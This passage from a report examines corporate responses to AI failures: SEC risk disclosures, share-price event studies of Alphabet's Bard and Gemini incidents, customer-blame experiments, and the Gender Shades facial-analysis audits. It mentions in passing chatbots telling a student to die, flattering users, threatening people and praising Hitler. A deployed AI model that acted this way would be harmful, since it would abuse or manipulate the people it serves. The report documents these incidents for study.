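Securities filings are a more regular record, because companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their important risks every year, whether or not the press covers them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies never disclosed the type of risk behind half of 1,901 incidents. They also compared the filings before and after each incident to see whether a failure changed what a company wrote.

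The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk. For each incident, they checked whether the company had already warned of that type of risk. They then checked whether the company included such a warning in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

| Warning before the incident | Warning or report afterwards | Incidents |
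|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors in January that its AI might produce "harmful content", so this incident belongs in the top row. Alphabet's next annual filing added one risk to its list of AI risks, violating people's rights of publicity, which was unrelated to the incident.

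Most companies did no more than Alphabet. Of the 845 incidents in the top row, companies left the warning unchanged after 378 and reworded it without adding anything about that risk after 368. They said more about the risk after 66. After another 23, about 1% of all 1,901 incidents, they referred to the product, technology or harm involved. One of the 23 was a fatal Tesla crash, after which the company named its Full Self-Driving feature in the warning. Companies reported the incident itself after the remaining ten.

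Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) asked a similar question in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, using a preregistered method. They matched 307 incidents to 21 companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the study found a specific disclosure for 1.3% of incidents, which would be about four. The two studies' results agree, which is reassuring, but both used the AI Incident Database and must share many incidents.

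The 99 incidents in the second row make up 9% of the 1,049 for which the company had not already warned of the risk. Even that share may overstate how often failures lead to new warnings, because 63 of the 99 incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding many AI risks to their filings. Some of those warnings would probably have appeared without the incident.

The comparison is lenient because it counts a general warning as disclosure of a very specific failure. Two language models checked 94 incidents from the top row, and each classified the warning as describing the harm in 89 of them, but in many cases only in general terms. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues counted a warning about any kind of AI harm as disclosure, 26% of all the incidents had no disclosure.

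Some companies may have said nothing because the incident was too small to matter to their investors. Amazon and Apple had rarely warned of the relevant risks when their AI systems injured workers or failed users. Even a serious incident may affect only a tiny part of such a large company's business. This fits the cost model, in which a company responds to its own losses rather than to the harm it causes.

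### A change that companies made together

Warnings about bias and toxic content became much more common. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 85% of the incidents that caused representational harm before 2024. Since then, that share has been 3% (2 of 62 incidents). One might conclude that years of embarrassment taught companies to take such failures seriously.

The details do not support that conclusion. Allmendinger and colleagues found 82 discrimination incidents involving companies that had not already disclosed the risk, and only one was followed by a disclosure in the next filing. If companies had been reacting to their own failures, many more disclosures should have followed.

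Microsoft was an early exception. In August 2018, more than two years after Tay, it told investors that its AI might rely on biased data and that problems with AI could damage its reputation. It also added warnings about privacy, security, false information and jobs. Other companies didn't follow for years. At the end of 2022, no more than 5% of companies disclosed any one of these five risks.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many companies began to disclose AI risks at about the same time. At the end of 2022, 13% of companies warned of any harm from AI. Two years later the share was 46%, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 57%. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 94% fell in 2023 or later, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of the same type at that company.

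This pattern suggests that companies were responding to something they all experienced, such as the sudden spread of generative AI. If they had mainly learned from Microsoft and other early companies, the warnings should have spread gradually from 2018. Warnings prompted mainly by each company's own failures should have appeared at different times.

Failures at other companies may still have contributed. An incident of the same type at another company preceded 98% of the new warnings, but such incidents were so frequent that almost any new warning would have followed one, whatever prompted it.

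ChatGPT may not have been the only shared cause either. More than a quarter of the new warnings appeared in the first three months of 2024, over a year after its release. By then, the EU had begun applying its new law to the largest online platforms and the US government had issued an executive order on AI. Allmendinger and colleagues can't separate the effects of these events, but they think the rise across so many types of risk suggests a shared shock rather than any single rule. Company lawyers may also have copied one another's wording.

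The change reached well beyond companies that develop AI. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of S&P 500 companies by the Conference Board, a business research group. It found that 72% of these large American companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. The study's title lists reputation before cybersecurity and regulation, but the 72% includes every kind of AI risk, so it does not show how many companies feared embarrassment.

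### Why a warning is not an investment

A company can warn investors about biased AI in one sentence, without hiring a researcher or changing a model, and that sentence can also cover later failures. Alphabet's January 2024 filing listed "discrimination" among its AI risks, so the company did not need a new warning about bias three weeks later, when Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after an uproar over its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers.

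Allmendinger and colleagues read the warnings that matched 951 incidents. For 365 of these incidents, the company named only itself as a victim, through lawsuits, fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. Managers who approve such a warning have at least recognised that an AI failure could hurt the business. That is an early step towards paying for alignment work, but they could decide that a patch or a better press office is enough.

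US law also gives companies some reason to stay silent. Investors can't sue a company under the main anti-fraud rule simply because it left out a risk, although the SEC can enforce the requirement to disclose it. A company may be in more legal trouble if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this with the misuse of user data.

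Disclosure could still improve safety indirectly, because managers may start to monitor a risk once their company has listed it. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. But outsiders can compare those records from year to year, which they can't do with a sentence about "harmful content".

The concrete changes that Allmendinger and colleagues mention followed other kinds of pressure. After an accident in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled and changed the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement earlier that year. Like Google when it removed its gorilla label, Meta removed a feature rather than changing how it worked.

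An unchanged filing is equally poor evidence that a company did nothing, because the company could retrain its chatbot and add new tests before every release without changing its warnings. The filings therefore can't show how often failures led to alignment work, only that companies seldom treated a particular failure as news for investors.

The sample covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it also leaves out several of the companies that matter most. Five companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of the matched incidents. The databases link OpenAI, which is excluded, to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Anthropic and X, the network where xAI's Grok posts, are also among the excluded companies with the most incidents. The results for Alphabet or Microsoft may not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which depend much more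 on a single kind of product. A chatbot scandal could matter to their investors even if the same scandal would hardly matter to Amazon.

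## What a failure costs: share prices and customers

Companies seldom tell investors about specific AI failures, but many expect failures to hurt them. Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies name reputational damage as a risk of AI, making it the most commonly named AI risk. In the cost model, how much a company should spend on prevention depends on the size of that damage. Besides courts and regulators, the damage can come from investors, who may sell the company's shares, and customers, who may leave.

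### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so researchers use an event study to estimate how much of a move came from one piece of news. They first look at a period before the news, often about a year, and measure how the share usually moves with the market. This gives two numbers. Beta (β) is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%, and alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. The researchers then calculate:

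expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2. On the day of the bad news, the market rises 1% and the share falls 6%. Without the news, the share should have risen 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −7.2%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $72 billion. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns of several days, in case the news leaked early or spread slowly.

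The $72 billion is investors' estimate of the future profit the company will lose, not a sum it has to pay, and the estimate may be wrong.

The main weakness of the method is noise. Alphabet's shares typically move by about 2% a day, so an abnormal return of less than about 4% on a single day could easily be chance. For a company worth $1 trillion, an event study of one failure therefore can't reliably detect a loss smaller than $40 billion. A $2 billion loss would be enough to make Pip's owner pay for the research programme on top of the patch, but it would lower this company's share price by only 0.2%. Averaging over many failures helps, because the noise shrinks with the square root of their number. With 100 failures, researchers could detect an average fall of about 0.4%.

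In lawsuits over share prices, experts usually subtract the movements of the market and the company's industry from the movement of its share price, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains. This can hide part of the damage if a failure at one AI company makes investors sell shares in the others. Suppose the market is flat, the failing company's share price drops 6%, and the same news lowers its rivals' share prices by 2%. If the company's share price normally moves in step with its industry, the calculation gives an abnormal return of −4%, although the failure caused the whole fall.

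### What event studies of AI failures have found

*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at the Wharton School, studied three news stories. In October 2018 the press reported that Amazon had tested a hiring program that marked down women's CVs. In November 2019 customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men, though New York's regulator later found no evidence of discrimination. The third story was Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru in December 2020.

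For each story, Chinchankar averaged the abnormal returns of ten large technology companies over the day of the news and the day before. The average was 0.12% for the Amazon story, 0.7% for Apple and −1.46% for Google. Only the Google result was statistically significant, and the ten companies gained 1.23% the next day. Other news on the same days could also have moved the shares, such as a US Postal Service proposal to raise prices, which would have affected Amazon. Chinchankar concluded that there was no evidence that the stock market disciplines companies for biased AI.

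The thesis is weak evidence that such failures cost companies nothing, because its design would miss most costs. If Amazon alone had lost 5% of its value, the average for the ten companies would have fallen by only half a percentage point. The thesis also dates the Apple Card story to 19 November, more than a week after the complaints spread, so investors had already had time to react.

One of Chinchankar's two checks on the method also gave a strange result. The ten companies' shares did 8.4% better than expected around the day Bill Gates left Microsoft's board, and one director's departure is unlikely to have caused this. The thesis gives the year as 2021, but Gates left in March 2020, when the start of the pandemic was causing large swings in share prices.

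*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger effect, an average abnormal return of −21.04% across five American financial companies that had AI incidents. That is more than ten times the loss that usually follows a corporate scandal.

An average of five companies can depend almost entirely on one of them. If four of the companies had lost 2% and the fifth 97%, the average would also be −21%. The five also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than similar companies without AI incidents. The researchers count this as part of the harm associated with AI incidents, but a company already in trouble may be less careful with its software, and investors may be selling its shares for other reasons. Something probably went badly wrong at one or more of these companies, but five cases can't show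 that AI was the cause, or that a typical AI failure costs a company a fifth of its value.

*Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 under the EU's data protection law, measuring each company's abnormal return from five days before the decision to five days after it. Earlier research on corporate misconduct had generally found losses of 1–2%. Only three of the 31 abnormal returns were statistically significant, all of them falls, and about one or two would be expected by chance alone. The paper concludes that companies treat a fine as a price and keep paying it, and cites Meta, which received four fines in 14 months.

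The data don't fully support that conclusion. Meta's shares had been so volatile that, after its €405 million fine in September 2022, only a fall of nearly a quarter would have counted as significant. The study links the largest significant fall, 13% at Amazon, to a €746 million fine that it dates to February 2022. Amazon had disclosed that fine the previous July, so the fall can't have been the market's first reaction to it. Many of the penalties also had little to do with AI. H&M, for example, was fined for keeping notes on its employees' private lives, and British Airways was fined after hackers stole its customers' data.

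A more recent result suggests that investors do react to some AI failures. Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) found smaller share-price reactions to incidents when the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. Perhaps the disclosure had already lowered the share price, so the incident lowered it less. Or the companies that disclose most may be very large, so a single incident matters less to them. If the first explanation is right, incidents should move share prices less now that most companies warn about AI.

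Event studies also leave out most failures. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US securities regulator. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when ChatGPT began flattering its users, and neither did xAI when Grok praised Hitler.

### Risks that investors price in advance

Investors may also value a company less before anything has gone wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied the two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, using environmental, social and governance ratings to measure how well companies manage social risks. Shares in companies with low ratings did 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies with high ratings, even after they adjusted for how much AI might raise each company's productivity. The difference came mostly from the social part of the rating, especially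 data privacy and security. Prices of options, which investors can use to insure against a fall in a share's price, also suggested that investors had become more worried about large losses.

If this is right, investors reward companies that look careful, and a company has a reason to invest in alignment work even without a scandal of its own. But an ESG rating depends largely on policies and published reports, which a company can improve without changing how any model behaves. The result also comes from a single two-week period, when low-rated and high-rated companies may have differed in other ways.

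Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they discussed, then tested whether shares that are sensitive to news about each kind earn different returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect, and coverage of that risk peaked mainly because of stories about new laws and policies, such as the EU AI Act. Shen reads this as a sign that investors care how clear AI policy is.

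None of the recurring topics in those articles matched discrimination or system failures closely enough to test. Shen had expected each such failure to affect only one company, and an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can mostly ignore a problem at one of them. The company's share price may still fall, but the large funds that own much of the stock market have little reason to press its managers about a chatbot's bigoted output.

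### Alphabet's two falls

The most famous example of an expensive AI failure is a mistake in an advertisement for Bard, Google's first competitor to ChatGPT. Asked about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope, Bard said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February 2023. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, and journalists reported a loss of $100 billion in market value.

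The market also fell that day, by about 1.1%. With a β of 1.2, Alphabet's expected return was −1.3% and its abnormal return was about −6.4%. Alphabet was then worth almost $1.4 trillion, so the abnormal loss came to $88 billion. This is far outside the stock's usual variation, so investors were clearly reacting to something about Alphabet.

Investors had reason to fear that Google was falling behind in search, its most profitable business. Microsoft had announced its new Bing the day before, and on the day the shares fell Google held an event in Paris that many viewers found underwhelming. Microsoft had estimated that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. If investors expected Google to lose ten points, they would expect its revenue to fall by about $20 billion a year. At a profit margin of 25% and a valuation of 18 times annual profit, that alone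 would take $90 billion off Google's value.

Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained errors, including wrong figures from the accounts of the clothing company Gap. A researcher publicised them within a week, but Microsoft's shares did not fall noticeably. Investors seem to have taken Bard's mistake as a sign that Alphabet could lose the search market, and they had no such fear about Microsoft. Part of the fall in Alphabet's shares may also have simply reversed a rise of more than 4% the day before the mistake came to light.

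Fear of competition can move share prices this far even when no product has failed. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a hypothetical account of AI disrupting office work by 2028. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reported that on the next trading day IBM fell 13%, and the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) warned that one widely read essay could now take billions off a company's value.

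Even if only 3% of Alphabet's $88 billion loss came from the mistake itself, that would still be $2.6 billion, enough to pay for a lot of alignment research. An event study couldn't separate that 3% from the rest.

The second fall followed Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on Thursday 22 February 2024, and Alphabet's shares had changed little by the end of the week. Over the weekend, users shared new complaints about Gemini's written answers, and on Monday the shares fell 4.4% while the market fell 0.4%. By the same calculation as before, the abnormal return was about −3.9%, or roughly $70 billion. Dating the failure to Thursday instead of Monday would have given a much smaller loss.

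This time no rival had launched a competing product the day before, so the failure probably explains more of the fall. But investors may still have been thinking about competition. Google had to switch off an image generator a year after Bard's mistake, which was another reason to doubt that the company could turn its research into products. A fall like this pressures managers to release better products sooner, which may mean more testing or less.

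Alphabet's shares recovered both times. They were above their earlier price by mid-May 2023, after Google had shown new AI products at its annual conference. In 2024 the recovery took about three weeks, and the last part of the rise came when Bloomberg reported that Apple was discussing using Gemini in iPhones. Either failure may still have caused a lasting loss, because the good news could have offset it. But managers who saw the price recover within months had little reason to remember either failure as a lasting financial penalty.

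### Whether customers blame the company

Experiments on customers avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change only one detail of a story. In *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021), participants read about a brand whose customers had been harmed by a mistake, which either an algorithm or a person had made. Over eight experiments, people judged the brand less harshly when an algorithm had made the mistake. They thought an algorithm had less of a mind than a person, and so held the algorithm less responsible for the harm.

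Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that people judged an algorithm's mistake more harshly when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, did a task that was a matter of judgement, or dealt directly with customers. All four apply to a chatbot like Pip, which has a name, was trained on data, recommends neighbourhoods and talks to travellers. Leniency towards AI failures is therefore more likely to protect a company whose software misprices a product than one whose chatbot insults people.

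*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) found a similar leniency towards discrimination, a failure closer to the gorilla label and to bigoted chatbots. Participants were asked about companies that treated women unfairly in hiring. They were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they did not think an algorithm was motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or consider it legally liable.

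The same studies found that companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduced inequality. If that applies to AI products generally, a company loses less from a failure but also gains less from fixing its root cause.

Customers' moods also affect how they respond to customer service chatbots. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) combined records from an international telecoms company with four experiments. When customers were already angry, a humanlike chatbot made them less satisfied, gave them a worse opinion of the company and made them less likely to buy from it again, because they had expected more from a chatbot that seemed human. It had no such effect on customers who weren't angry. A company can reduce this effect by making its chatbot seem less human, even without improving its answers.

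The researchers ran these experiments before most people had used ChatGPT. People who now use a chatbot every day may forgive its mistakes more readily, or may expect more of it. Many of the experiments also asked people what they thought of an imaginary company, and giving an opinion is easier than leaving a service they rely on. Bing gained users during the weeks when its chatbot was threatening people, and some ChatGPT subscribers demanded the return of the model that had flattered them. Customers' behaviour in those two cases gave managers little reason to fear losing them.

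### When one failure hurts every company

People may also hold one company's failure against other companies. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2022) tested this with 3,724 participants in 13 experiments, mostly about government services such as benefit payments. Participants learned that either an AI system or a human official had failed, then judged how likely another AI system or another official was to fail. They generalised more from one AI system to another than from one person to another, because they thought AI systems differed less from one another than people do.

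In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) give two conditions for a crisis to spread from one company to others. The failing company must make people think of the others, for example because they are in the same industry or also advertise their use of AI. The failure must also look like a sign of a problem across the whole group. They cite a case in which a Cruise self-driving car injured a pedestrian, leading to wider distrust of autonomous vehicles. After *Sports Illustrated* was found to have published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, people began to question other publications that used AI.

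These are selected examples, and Wang and Laufer don't measure how much the other companies lost. Durongkadej and colleagues give the only figure: AI incidents at the five financial companies reduced share prices across the industry by 0.13% over three days. That is small for each company but can be large in total. If the rest of an industry is worth $2 trillion, a 0.13% fall is a loss of $2.6 billion, more than the $2.1 billion a $10 billion bank would lose if its shares fell 21%.

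In *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, Trent (2026) argues that careful companies suffer for their competitors' mistakes and should therefore invest as if their own failures would count against all AI. That would be good for the industry, but shared blame can give each company a reason to invest less.

Suppose ten equally large travel companies run chatbots like Pip. As before, each has a 10% yearly chance of a failure that costs $100 million, and a $1 million patch cuts that chance to 2%. If customers blame only the company that failed, each company buys the patch, as Pip's owner did. If customers blame all ten equally, each loses $10 million whenever any of them fails. The patch then saves its buyer $800,000 a year instead of $8 million, so no company buys it.

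All ten are worse off as a result. Without patches, they can expect one failure a year between them, which costs each company $10 million. If all ten bought the patch, each would pay $1 million for it and expect to lose $2 million to failures. Every company would gain $7 million from an agreement to buy patches, but each would save a little more by breaking the agreement while the other nine kept it.

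In this example, blame moves from the company that failed to its rivals. If the company instead loses the full $100 million and people also distrust its rivals, it has as much reason to buy the patch as before, but it ignores the extra harm to them. Longoni and colleagues measured what people expected of the second system, not whether they blamed the first one less, so their result fits either case.

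A company's market share also matters. If Pip's owner had half the market and bore half of the $100 million, the patch would save it $4 million, so it would buy the patch even with shared blame. OpenAI and Google, with more than a billion users each, can't leave the reputation of chatbots to others the way a small company can. They also have more to gain when a rival's failure sends customers to them, but that happens only if people can tell the companies apart. Wang and Laufer advise companies caught up in a rival's crisis to emphasise how their own technology or processes differ. A company could do that by showing that its model fails less often, but issuing a statement would be cheaper.

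## What happens when companies are publicly named

Customers can prefer a more reliable product only if someone measures how often each product fails. In 2018 two researchers did this for software that guesses people's gender from photographs, and they named the companies that sold it. A follow-up study retested those products six months later and added two that the first study had left out, which makes this work closer to an experiment than most studies of AI failures.

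### The audit and the retest

Joy Buolamwini, the student who had to put on a white mask before a face detector would track her, ran the first study with Timnit Gebru. For *Gender Shades* (2018), they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified the members' skin types, which let the researchers compare four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Earlier test collections made this difficult. In one released by the US government, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women.

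In April and May 2017, the study "Gender Shades" tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii, on official portraits. Each classifier misidentified the gender of at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. People in official portraits are well lit and face the camera, so the software would probably have done worse on everyday photographs.

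The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, so the companies had time to respond before The New York Times published the names on 9 February 2018. One of the auditors, Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research at the time, and Microsoft was one of the companies named.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports an August 2018 test of new versions of all three products on the same portraits. The test also included Amazon's face software, Rekognition, because police were using it, and software from Kairos, a small company whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

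| Company | Named in February 2018 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on everyone, 2017 | Errors on everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 31.4% | not measured | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | not measured | 22.5% | not measured | 6.6% |

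Microsoft's errors on the roughly 270 portraits of darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to about four. The retest excluded any face the software failed to detect, so it could not measure the problem Buolamwini had first noticed.

### Whether naming the companies caused the improvement

In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates similar to those of the three named companies a year earlier. If the named companies had improved because image classifiers were getting better quickly across the industry, Amazon and Kairos should have had low error rates by then too.

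Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so we can't subtract their improvement from that of the named companies. Suppose Kairos had started with an error rate of 34.7%, the same as the worst of the named companies. Its error rate would then have fallen by 12.2 percentage points without anyone naming it. Microsoft's fell by 19.3 points, Face++'s by 30.4 and IBM's by 17.7, so naming would explain about 7 points of Microsoft's fall, 18 of Face++'s and 5.5 of IBM's. If Kairos did not improve at all, naming could explain each fall entirely. If Kairos started at 40%, naming would explain almost none of IBM's fall.

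The two unnamed companies, Kairos and Amazon, also differed from the others in ways that could distort the comparison. Kairos had followed the first audit closely, so the publicity may have influenced it too. Amazon was already under pressure over Rekognition, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, had tested in July 2018. Both influences would make the effect of naming look smaller than it was. But Microsoft and IBM may have had better staff for this kind of work than Kairos did, which would make the effect look larger.

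The timing supports a link between the audit and the companies' updates but doesn't show whether the private warning or the publicity mattered more. IBM released a new version 66 days after the warning and two weeks after the newspaper story, so it had probably started work before the public knew. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. IBM was the fastest and improved the least, as we might expect if thorough repairs take longer, although three companies are too few to establish that. Microsoft and IBM referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

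Naming several companies at once may have helped. A company named alone can wait for the story to fade, but Microsoft, IBM and Face++ each risked the other two fixing the problem first and advertising the fix. This competition may also explain why Face++ improved the most, even though Raji and Buolamwini found little public response from it in English.

Some of the other changes Raji and Buolamwini list are less convincing. They count Microsoft's Aether committee among the organisational changes after the audit and date it to March 2018, but Microsoft had set up the committee by 2017.

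### What the companies repaired

By this report's definitions, the updates were more than patches, because these companies kept the feature and made it more accurate, whereas Google stopped using its gorilla label. IBM and Microsoft suggested that more varied training data was part of the solution, though neither published enough detail for outsiders to check the claim.

IBM also looked for the cause of the errors. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) digitally changed people's skin tone in photographs and found that it did not drive the errors. They then cropped out the hair and found that hair length did not drive them either. However, lip and eye makeup strongly predicted that the software would call a face female. Buolamwini and Gebru had similarly suspected that darker skin might go together with facial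 shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

This research meets the first section's test for alignment work, because it would be useful even if IBM stopped selling the product. It also casts doubt on the repairs, because a company could raise its score by adding photographs of darker-skinned women and still have a model that relies on makeup. That model would do well on parliamentary portraits but badly on women who present themselves differently.

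#### Tasks that nobody had audited

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested whether the improvement extended to other tasks. They tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks, using photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. When they ran the test in October 2019, auditors had publicly named Microsoft and Amazon for errors in guessing gender, but not Clarifai. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each company's best and worst groups, in percentage points.

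| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Guessing age, to within eight years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Noticing a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Detecting a face | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Microsoft's gap on gender classification is one photograph out of 400. On age classification, both Microsoft and Amazon did far worse on darker-skinned women than on their best group. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors test, which the cost model also predicts.

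The age results fit that prediction better than the other results in the table. Amazon had almost no gap in detecting faces, although Raji and colleagues knew of no pressure on it to close one. On smiles, all three companies did worst on lighter-skinned men. Clarifai's smaller gap on age doesn't show that it was fair, since it guessed only 55% of all ages correctly. No earlier measurements exist for any of these tasks, so the age gaps may have been even larger before the first audit.

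Later tests suggest that the improvements in guessing gender did not fully carry over to other pictures. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's software on another collection of photographs and found that both were still least accurate on African-American women. *Two-Face* (2021) altered photographs with filters, such as one that imitates newsprint, and found that the gaps in guessing gender widened, mostly to the disadvantage of Black people. Heavy filters would confuse any such software, but the extra errors should have been spread more evenly if the companies had removed the cause of the gaps.

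Some researchers also doubt that companies should have been improving gender classification at all. Raji and colleagues point out that software that sorts everyone into "male" and "female" can harm transgender people even when it works as designed. Publishing an audit score encourages companies to raise it, whether or not the product should be sold.

### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, called the 2019 audit misleading and raised several objections to it in AWS's response, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

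Wood's main objection was that guessing someone's gender, which he called facial analysis, is a different task from facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person and is what police use. In a commentary on the press coverage, the think tank ITIF (2019) agreed that journalists had confused the two. Wood and ITIF were right that an error rate on one task doesn't give the error rate on the other. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini replied that people need to check for harmful bias in every system that analyses faces. A group of AI researchers defended the audit in an open letter in April 2019. They said the audit had shown the need for careful testing by race and sex together and had not claimed to measure the accuracy of facial recognition, DevClass reported.

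Later that year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published evidence supporting the auditors' wider concern. It tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. These results do not show how well Rekognition worked. Wood had explained that nobody could download Amazon's system to test it as NIST did.

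Wood also complained that the auditors had not said what confidence threshold they used. Amazon advised police to ignore any match with a confidence below 99%. Such a threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%, because IBM counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. In the first audit, IBM's software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would discard more answers for them than for any other group.

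Amazon also could not be sure that its customers followed its advice. A sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, told Gizmodo that it did not set or use a threshold.

Amazon's best argument was that the auditors had tested an old version. Wood said the company had made significant improvements in November 2018, after the retest but before its publication in January. Amazon had also run its own test on 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between groups. Outsiders could not check that test, but it is consistent with the tiny gap that Raji and colleagues measured in October 2019.

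If Wood's dates are right, Amazon did much of the work before this audit named the company, which weakens the case that the audit caused the improvement. Amazon could instead have been responding to the ACLU's test, or to the attention that the first audit had drawn to the whole industry. In either case, a company's public denial doesn't reliably show what its engineers are doing.

### The pauses in sales to police

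In June 2020 the three large American companies from the audits went beyond improving their scores. IBM left the face-recognition market. Days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, saying it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed its use.

The companies acted within weeks of George Floyd's murder by a police officer, during nationwide protests that probably determined the timing. Both audits had been public for more than a year without prompting this response, but they had given campaigners numbers to cite. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling to police, as did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. In May 2019, Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption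 of the technology. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she also urged lawmakers to cover all face-analysis tasks, not only recognition.

Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). It said in June 2024 that the pause was still in force, and there has been no public sign since then that it has ended. But the promise is narrower than it sounds:

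- In 2024 Amazon defended supplying Rekognition to the FBI, as Computer Weekly reported.
- A former employee alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold the service to UK police and indirectly to Russia. Amazon denied breaking its promise, according to Biometric Update.
- Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 to analyse them with Rekognition, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon's pause concerned police and did not mention armies. The company said it could not see what its customers did with its services.

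The pauses did not stop American police from using face recognition, because other companies sell it. Guariglia (2025), writing for the campaign group EFF in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is accurate. Congress has not passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reports that in September 2026 some members of Congress revived a bill that would require federal agencies to get Congress's explicit permission for biometric surveillance.

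Pausing sales of a model changes who can buy it but not the model itself, so it isn't alignment work. It may still prevent more harm than improving the model's accuracy would. Police can use even a perfectly accurate system to follow people at a protest, and no retraining would fix that problem.

### Mines and data breaches

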